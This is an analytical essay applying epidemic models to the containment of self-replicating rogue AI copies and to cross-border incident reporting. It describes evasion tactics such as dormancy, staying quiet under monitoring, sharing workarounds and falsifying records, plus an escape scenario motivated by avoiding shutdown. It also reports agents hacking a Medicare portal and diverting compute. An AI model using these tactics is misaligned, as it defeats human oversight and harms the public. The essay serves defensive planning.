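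Destroying every stock of smallpox or every copy of a rogue AI would not make its return impossible. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. Someone with enough chips could likewise train a new model with the same abilities as a deleted one.

### How rogue AI scores

The chance of eradicating a rogue AI population would depend on where it could run.

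| Condition | Smallpox | Polio | Large model on servers | Small model on household devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reservoir | Yes | Mostly | No, because of protected hosting and willing hosts | No |
| Effective measure | Vaccine | Vaccines, with some risk from the oral one | Shutdown and repair | Shutdown, but often no repair |
| Practical diagnosis | Easy | Hard | Fairly easy if somebody is looking | Hard |
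| Political will | Strong by the end | Strong, but tested by delays | Probably strong | Probably weak |

Rogue copies of large models are the easiest to detect, because their file transfers and heavy use of chips stand out. The owners of those chips also have good reason to act. Cooperating countries could probably eliminate these copies from their own networks and then keep detecting new ones that arrive from elsewhere, as countries without endemic polio do with imported cases.

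A population of rogue AI copies on household devices fails or nearly fails every condition for eradication. Zhou and Freeman say it would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. The owner of an infected TV box also loses little, so there is little pressure on anyone to pay for a clean-up.

The score measures how hard it would be to remove the last copies if R stayed above one long enough for them to reach places like household devices. A low score doesn't mean that a population would establish itself, because if R were below one everywhere, copies would die out even on badly maintained household devices.

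### When could people live with it?

People already live with a permanent population of hostile programs, despite continuing police efforts to reduce it. Spamhaus, which tracks online abuse, counted 15,226 servers controlling networks of infected machines in the second half of 2023, 21,425 in the second half of 2025, and 14,952 in the first half of 2026. The number rises and falls but never approaches zero. An international operation in November 2026 seized 235 servers, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026), which is about a tenth of the control servers Spamhaus counted in an average month.

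Doing even less is sometimes sensible. Jisc (2014), which runs the network for British universities, switched off its own monitoring for Conficker because the worm posed little threat and the system produced only a handful of alerts a day. It still passed on reports from other organisations.

A small rogue AI population could be tolerable in the same way if its copies only sent spam or wasted electricity, their number stayed stable, and keeping it stable cost less than eliminating them. This would count as control under the Dahlem Workshop's definition.

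However, the average harm per copy is a poor guide if a copy could occasionally do something catastrophic, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Suppose 1,000 copies are always running, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 0.04 per cent. If the daily chance per copy is instead one in a million, the yearly chance is about 31 per cent, which no government should accept.

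A small population would also be intolerable if it were close to the size above which copies could cooperate well enough to grow in number. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, switching to a somewhat better model lowers that size from 463 copies to about 90, so a stable group of 200 that switched could start to grow.

Jisc could stop watching for Conficker because its makers had abandoned it and the number of vulnerable computers was falling. Anyone who decided to tolerate a rogue AI population would have to keep counting the copies and reconsider the decision whenever a more capable open-weight model came out.

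## What changes when the spreading thing can adapt and plan?

When defenders blocked the 250 internet addresses that Conficker tried each day, the worm could not adapt, so its human makers had to write a new version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day. An AI copy might do that work itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took about a day to get around the company's block on their old method and build a new message board.

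Germs also change under treatment, but only through mutation and selection. They can't learn about a vaccine in advance and prepare for it, as a rogue AI might do with a planned countermeasure. The epidemic argument is weakest where it assumes that the copies will keep behaving as they did before.

### Copies that react to removal

In the birth-and-death model, removing some copies faster has no effect on how often the others reproduce. Copies that plan could respond by reproducing more often. If defenders halve the average survival time and the copies double their copying rate, R stays the same. Researchers have begun to look for this reaction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down an agent's services to free up resources, and the researchers check whether the agent replicates itself.

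R still means the same thing if copies react, but last week's R becomes a poor forecast of next week's. Copies that hurry are also easier to detect, because every extra attempt to enter a machine leaves more traces.

A new trick can spread faster among AI copies than a mutation does among germs. A drug-resistant bacterium has to outbreed its rivals, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted line starts out rare. If learning works well enough, adaptation is faster when offspring inherit what their parents learned, and faster still when the system designs its own improvements.

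OpenAI's agents passed on what they had learned without copying any weights. The agent that founded the July message board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger remaining budget, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR describes how agents developed increasingly effective methods of falsifying their own records and packaged those methods for others on the board.

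This kind of sharing undermines herd immunity. A patched machine is safe only until one copy finds another way in, and then every copy that learns of it can follow. But copies need a channel to share what they find, so closing their message boards would force each one to discover the way in on its own.

### Copies that wait

Some bacteria survive antibiotics without being resistant. These "persisters" become inactive, and many drugs work only on active cells. Resistant bacteria may later emerge from the survivors, according to *From biofilm tolerance to antimicrobial resistance*. A rogue copy could do something similar by shutting down its model and leaving a small program to restart it months later. Until then it would count as a stored file, using no AI chips and contacting nobody.

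Suppose 100 copies out of 10,000 become dormant, and each disappears only when somebody wipes or replaces its machine, which happens after 300 days on average. In the earlier example, defenders who cut survival to four days got rid of the active copies in about 110 days. About 70 dormant copies would still be there at that point, so the earlier method of deciding when to end a campaign fails. Unless defenders could find the dormant copies by searching disks, they would have to wait more than six years to be 95 per cent sure that none remained.

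The growth equation still holds, though. A dormant copy does not replicate, so a population that is dormant most of the time grows very slowly. People also repair flaws and improve their defences while copies are dormant.

### Money and human helpers

A copy with an income could rent servers, so repairing every software flaw would not stop it from spreading. In Fortune (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger cites a recent incident in which a Chinese AI agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

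The arithmetic of births and deaths still applies, with money as the limit instead of vulnerable machines. Running a copy on one rented A100 chip costs $24 to $48 a day. If all the copies together could make at most $1 million a day, for example from fraud, that would support about 21,000 to 42,000 copies. Any more would only take income from the others. Banks and payment companies could lower this ceiling by closing accounts.

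Copies could also pay, deceive or threaten people. Krueger's list includes an agent that published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code. Human helpers are a particular problem for ring strategies, because responders can list the machines a copy could reach over a network but not those an accomplice could reach with a USB stick. But payments to helpers leave records, and police can question and arrest the people paid.

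### Removal favours the copies that are hardest to find

Drug-resistant tumours frequently grow from rare cells that were present before treatment, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Tumor Evolution*. Treatment kills the other cells, and the rare ones take over.

The same could happen with rogue AI. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 copies are unusually quiet, and each copy sets up a new one every 6 days on average. Defenders introduce monitoring, after which ordinary copies survive only 4 days but quiet copies still last 30.

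| Day | Ordinary copies | Quiet copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 4,300 | 380 | 4,700 |
| 20 | 1,900 | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| 30 | 800 | 5,500 | 6,300 |
| 40 | 350 | 21,000 | 21,000 |

The total number of copies falls for almost three weeks, and responders would think they were winning. By day 34 the total is back to 10,000, and 94 per cent of the copies are quiet. The average R on the first day was about 0.7, so responders would have wrongly expected the outbreak to end. To see that it would not, they would have had to calculate R separately for ordinary copies (0.67) and quiet ones (5).

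A quiet copy, which uses its chips lightly and probes few machines, usually takes longer to reproduce. If it needs more than 30 days to set up a successor, its R is also below one, and the whole population dies out. The best monitoring is therefore the kind that copies can evade only by reproducing more slowly.

Weak monitoring can make matters worse. Even drug doses too low to stop bacteria from growing can select for resistant ones, according to *Recognition–decision–execution*. A defence that catches only the most careless copies would likewise leave the ones that are harder to find. Cadotte recommends that defenders check which lines of descent remain after a safeguard has acted.

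### Does control have to be perfect?

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They argue that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations. According to Stuff, a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. The three want people to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

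They are right about the direction of selection, but an outbreak can end without perfect control. A shrinking population makes only a limited number of further copies, which limits the chances for an evasive variant to appear. If copies reproduce every six days and survive for four, 10,000 of them leave about 20,000 descendants before dying out. If one descendant in 100,000 is evasive, the chance of at least one evasive descendant is 18 per cent. Cutting survival to two days reduces the number of descendants to 5,000 and the chance to 5 per cent. The chance would be higher if copies deliberately looked for ways to hide.

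How soon AI could evolve like this is disputed. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open environments do the selecting and human control erodes. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites Palisade's trials as a sign that AI could move into an ecosystem scenario, and argues that governments should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry's objection bears on how likely an outbreak is, but once one has started, the copies are already in an ecosystem scenario.

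To make the question measurable, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking an AI system for five properties: it can create new instances, its prompts or memories persist in them, something makes those prompts or memories vary, something selects among the variants, and the system has access to the outside world. An OpenClaw agent has at least two of these properties, because it can rewrite its own text files and use the internet. Nobody has shown that differences between such files affect which agents leave descendants.

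### Several measures at once

Doctors deal with resistance in infections such as tuberculosis and HIV by giving patients several drugs at once, because a germ that resists one drug is usually still vulnerable to another.

Suppose one copy in 1,000 can evade a disk scan, and one in 1,000 can evade an alert for heavy chip use. If defenders use only the scan, about 10 of 10,000 copies survive it and can multiply again before the alert is ready. If defenders use both together, about one copy in a million evades both, so there is a 99 per cent chance that all 10,000 are caught.

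This works only if the measures are independent. If half the copies that evade the scan also evade the alert, five survive. Two security products that rely on the same network logs could easily miss the same copies. A disk scan, an alert for chip use and a block on connections between machines are closer to independent, because a copy would need a different trick to evade each.

The measures also have to reach every copy. Bacteria deep inside a biofilm, a slimy layer they live in together, may receive less of a drug than those at the surface. Similarly, a copy on a television box that only an internet provider monitors may face fewer of the measures. Cadotte's example of the two types of machine showed that alternating between measures is no substitute for combining them.

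AI copies can also prepare for a measure if they learn of it in advance, and a copy that finds a way around it can tell the others. If one copy in 1,000 evades a measure, all 1,000 could be evading it within a day. Defenders should therefore test their measures in private and introduce them all at the same time.

### Weaknesses that germs don't have

Copies with the same weights and similar instructions tend to have the same blind spots. Defenders who capture one copy can run it thousands of times in an isolated laboratory to test each measure before using it on the rest, which police can't do with a criminal gang.

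Copies that behave alike are also easier to recognise as a group. The Toronto worm, for example, systematically reused stolen passwords from one machine to the next. Guan and colleagues caution that a future attacker could direct the worm to use its reasoning to hide such traces.

The most capable models can run in the fewest places. Air and colleagues point out that a rogue system at the frontier would have to steal or recreate its weights and might need specialised hardware. A small model can run on household devices, but it plans badly. So no copy can currently be both as capable as the best models and as hard to find as malware on a television box, though this protection weakens as small models improve. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computing power doesn't become scarce as a population grows, so their model can't show where growth would stop.

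Copies may also compete with each other. In Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the evolution of parasites that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. OpenAI's agents used signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work, but METR found that they still sometimes came into conflict.

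Defenders shouldn't count on such conflicts. Some of the same agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, to get information for the group. Others acted as recruiters and pressed agents that were low on budget to take part.

Defenders also have AI, and probably far more chips to run it on. But they should avoid depending on the same model that is copying itself, because their AI would share the copies' blind spots.

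### Two scenarios

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, imagines a leading AI company called OpenBrain whose systems become more capable than people. A timeline built on it adds rogue replication, which begins in mid-2026 and reaches about 100,000 copies by November. The copies are still too limited then to be a major concern.

To grow from one copy in mid-June to 100,000 in mid-November, the population must double about every nine days. If copies survive for 30 days on average, R is about 3.3. Defenders could stop this growth by removing the average copy within nine days, so the timeline implies that they fail to remove copies this quickly for five months, even though people know the copies exist. If each of the 100,000 copies ran on two H100 chips, together they would occupy about 1 per cent of the world's total computing power. Renting one A100 for each copy would cost $2.4 million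 to $4.8 million a day.

November has passed, and nobody has documented such a population. One that large would almost certainly have been noticed. The timeline was nearly right about AI's ability to copy itself, since Palisade published its copying trials in May 2026 and the Toronto group described its worm in June. But as far as anyone knows, nobody has released such a system, so the missing population is little evidence against the growth and removal rates the timeline assumed. Air and colleagues add that current systems may not have a persistent motive to replicate.

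A companion piece considers what would happen if Agent-4, a far more capable system, escaped from OpenBrain in October 2027 after discovering plans to shut it down. It compares several stories about escaped AI. In two where the AI wins quickly, it hides from the start, so the removal rate is close to zero, and it wins by becoming more capable as well as more numerous. In another, computing power is scarce, progress is slow, and escaped AI systems are only one problem among many. The author leans towards a version in which Agent-4 stays hidden, to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips, and develops its successor outside the company's data centres.

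Those last two assumptions conflict, because training a better model takes a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide. In one of the stories, the AI avoids this problem by continuing to improve inside its own company, at the company's expense. Such an AI could become very dangerous even with an R of zero, meaning it never copies itself.

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether agents inside AI companies could start rogue deployments. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports METR's conclusion that the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one, but that it would probably fail if people actively investigated or tried to shut it down. *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, by Vermes, quotes METR as expecting such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

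### When counting copies stops helping

Reliable replication is too low a threshold for concluding that shutting down servers no longer works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold there, and argues that crossing it could lead to a "point of no return" for human oversight. The Conficker worm replicated reliably on millions of machines, and its makers adapted it to the defence, yet defenders could still count infected machines to tell whether they were making progress.

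Whether an epidemic model is informative depends on how quickly the copies adapt. It is useful as long as defenders can introduce a measure, see its effect and adjust it before the copies get round it. If copies can routinely notice a new measure, find a way round it and share the solution before defenders can introduce the next one, the model stops being informative, because R will have changed by the time anyone has measured it. At about that speed of adaptation, the number of copies also stops indicating the danger, because a single survivor could rebuild the population or attack the systems that search for it. Defenders would then need a model of conflict, in which each side chooses its actions by anticipating the other's.

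People who think AI would soon cross this line often cite war games, but these games reflect the players' beliefs about such an AI. In one, described in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, the players unplugged servers around the world and still lost, because a very capable AI was already hiding on a few computers. In RAND's exercise, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to rogue AI that had spread so widely. Both games gave the AI a long head start.

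The counterargument is that even a rogue AI that plans brilliantly needs chips, electricity and a network connection. It loses some of these each time defenders remove a copy, so removal rates would still matter, as losses do in a war, but they wouldn't be enough to predict who wins.

Current systems probably can't yet run independently while getting round new defences faster than defenders introduce them. OpenAI's agents got round a blocked channel within about a day, which is faster than most organisations can introduce a new defence. But they were running on the company's own chips, and their activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended. The Toronto worm ran independently and adapted to each target, but it faced no defenders who changed their methods. Researchers could test both abilities together by introducing a new defence every few days on an isolated network and timing how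 long the copies take to get round it.

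## Who has to cooperate, and does it require central surveillance?

OpenAI's agents got around a blocked channel in about a day, so people hunting rogue copies in different companies and countries would need to share what they know almost as fast. A single authority could ensure this by watching all the world's large computers. The smallpox campaign worked with far less central power, though it didn't rely only on goodwill.

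### Rivals, rewards and force

In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet delegate Viktor Zhdanov called on WHO to eradicate smallpox. WHO set up a programme the next year, but according to the history site Bunk, it had little money for years while WHO concentrated on malaria, a campaign that the United States backed. Later the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine, and the United States paid for the smallpox campaign in western and central Africa. The two countries did this without trusting each other. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, later revealed that his country had been secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

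Cooperation on smallpox was easier than it would be on rogue AI, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had smallpox at home. They helped by sending supplies abroad, and neither had to let its rival inspect its own territory. Rogue copies would probably run on American and Chinese machines, and both governments treat AI chips as strategic assets.

In India, most of the 130,000 people who searched for smallpox cases were the country's own health workers. *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) challenges histories sponsored by the US government's disease-control agency, which credit eradication to small groups of Americans who carried one method from country to country.

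The smallpox campaign also paid people to report cases. India raised its reward as the disease became rarer, to 1,000 rupees in 1975, and WHO offered $1,000 worldwide in 1978. Large rewards are affordable when few cases remain, and a well-publicised reward that nobody claims is evidence that the disease has gone. A similar reward for rogue copies would give the owner of an infected television box a reason to report it. However, people could start a copy themselves and then report it, so responders should pay only if the machine's records show that the copy came from elsewhere.

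Between 1973 and 1975, American doctors working for WHO in South Asia intimidated local health officials and coerced people to contain the last smallpox outbreaks. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* describes a case from Bihar in 1975, found by the historian Paul Greenough, in which health officials brought police to a tribal family's house. Coerced vaccination was uncommon, according to the article, though vaccinators often came at hours that were nearly impossible for working people. Force helped contain outbreaks, but the resentment may have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns. Responders to rogue AI would also be tempted to use force when only a few stubborn computer owners remained, but they would need those owners' help again in the next outbreak.

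### Why countries report late

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to report dangerous outbreaks. A government has 48 hours to assess whether an event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets any two of these criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

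Governments still delay reporting outbreaks. China had cases of SARS from November 2002 but didn't report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. Some countries lack the laboratories to recognise a new disease, and local officials may fear blame. Reporting can also hurt a country's economy. South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

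WHO can't punish a government for staying silent about an outbreak. But the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations lets it act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them, so governments gain less from hiding outbreaks than they used to.

AI companies have similar reasons for silence. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general announced an investigation.

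### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and lets the government check their claims.

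The definition of an incident is very narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

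A California official told legislators in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. By the same reading, a company whose agent was copying itself across rented servers might not have to report it until somebody was hurt. Even if the company did have to report it, it would have 15 days to do so, and a population of copies that doubled every five days would grow eightfold in that time. SB 53's reporting duty also applies only to developers. A hospital that found a copy wouldn't have to report it, though it could do so through the state's portal, which is open to the public according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

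The report only has to give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A cloud provider wouldn't know from those details what to search for.

The health regulations set a lower threshold. An escaped copy would be unexpected and could spread to other countries, so two of the four answers would already be yes. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend that AI companies report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields or reveal a security failure. To avoid slowing the response, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

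The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code calls for reporting "without undue delay" and applies throughout a model's life. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so reporting duties that begin only when a model goes on sale would not have covered them.

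### Three months to tell Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from messages the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach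 nine days after the email was sent.

No copies spread in this case. The last column shows what the same delays would mean if they had.

| Delay | Days | Growth if copies doubled every five days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | up to 54 | about 1,800-fold |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency | at least 29 | about 56-fold |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 | about 3.5-fold |

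Over the whole three months, one copy would have become about 350,000.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised and said the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A 15-day reporting limit would have roughly halved the second delay but not shortened the first and longest, when the evidence was in OpenAI's records but nobody had found it.

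A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had warned about this dependence on developers. It found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. Models may behave differently in tests, and people can run and alter open-weight models with little oversight. The study also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that developers rehearse their emergency procedures.

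Health authorities become much more alarmed about a new animal virus once one person has passed it to another. A possible equivalent threshold for rogue AI is a second-generation copy, meaning one that an escaped copy has set up by itself. A first escape would require a report to the government, and a second-generation copy would require immediate warnings to cloud providers and other countries.

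### Quarantining infected homes

The best evidence that people can clean up an infection without central surveillance comes from a European internet provider with several million customers. Shadowserver, a non-profit, sends network operators daily lists of addresses where it has seen signs of infection. The provider matched those addresses to its customers.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 123 internet customers whose household devices were infected with Mirai malware. Their provider quarantined 40 of them, limiting them to 41 approved websites and a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed the same advice to another 40 and told the remaining 43 nothing for two weeks.

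| Treatment | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. Almost a third of them mentioned running antivirus software on a PC, which can't clean a camera, but more than a third mentioned disconnecting a device, which stops it from spreading anything.

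The results are probably better than they would be for rogue AI. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which helps explain why so many customers got rid of it without being told. A copy of a rogue AI that survived restarts would last longer. Reinfection was also rare. Only five of the 97 customers the provider had quarantined earlier caught Mirai again within five months, although most vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught it again within an hour. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

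Quarantine reduced the median time infected by about 60 per cent. If it cut the average lifetime of AI copies by as much, an R of 2 would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would shrink, but an R of 5 would fall only to about 2. Those figures assume that the provider learns of every copy, but Shadowserver saw only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors picked up each day. If the provider quarantined only a tenth of copies, an R of 2 would fall only to 1.9, so better detection would help more than stronger powers.

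Providers also have little reason to pay for this work. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk. Thirteen of the 97 customers in the earlier group complained about the disruption, and five threatened to cancel. Noroozian also finds in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine works but is costly.

Customers lost little privacy. Shadowserver had the infected addresses and didn't need to know whose they were. The provider could identify the customers without reading anyone's traffic. But Shadowserver finds many infections because they attack decoy machines, and an AI copy that chose its targets carefully might never attack one.

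### Three ways to organise a response

Governments could monitor computing power centrally. They could instead require companies to report copies of a rogue AI and leave whoever runs the machine or network to remove them, or they could rely on voluntary coalitions.

| | Central monitoring | Mandatory reporting, local action | Voluntary coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Heavy chip use in large data centres, but few household devices | Whatever owners and providers notice | Whatever members choose to share |
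| Speed | Possibly minutes, once somebody recognises a copy | Hours or days for removal, up to 15 days for a report under SB 53 | Hours if members already know each other, otherwise weeks |
| Cost in privacy and power | High, since one body holds everyone's usage records | Moderate, since most records stay with companies | Low, but members answer to nobody |
| If one country stays out | Nobody can see copies there | Warnings from there come late, but other countries can still find arrivals | Depends on whether the measure has to work everywhere |

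The main argument for central monitoring is that one body could connect evidence that different companies hold, which OpenAI and Hugging Face were slow to do in July. But a central body with only usage records would struggle as much as a cloud provider to tell a rogue copy from an honest customer. To find copies on television boxes, it would have to watch household internet connections around the world. A government with that power could use it against journalists or political opponents, and an attacker who broke in would get everyone's records at once.

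An authority could get much of the benefit without a central database. It could send every provider a description of a known copy and require each one to search its own records and report only matches. This would be slower than a live central system, and it would miss copies nobody had described yet.

Local detection can work, as it did at Hugging Face in July, and mandatory reporting would make others more likely to learn of such a discovery in time. A voluntary coalition can start sooner because it needs no new law, but it depends on members disclosing bad news about themselves. OpenAI took at least 29 days to do that in the Medicare case.

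The damage one uncooperative country does depends on the countermeasure. If defenders are trying to block every internet address a worm might use, as the Conficker Working Group did, the worm's makers may need only one that was missed. Removing copies depends less on every country taking part. In the earlier example, fast removal held the population to about 13 copies even with one arriving each day. A country could therefore keep its own networks nearly clear while a neighbour did nothing, but it would have to keep searching for new copies indefinitely.

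If a single copy could cause a catastrophe, 13 copies would be too many, and the case for more intrusive monitoring would be stronger. But that monitoring would still cover only the countries that agreed to it, and a government that hides an outbreak is unlikely to let foreigners monitor its data centres.
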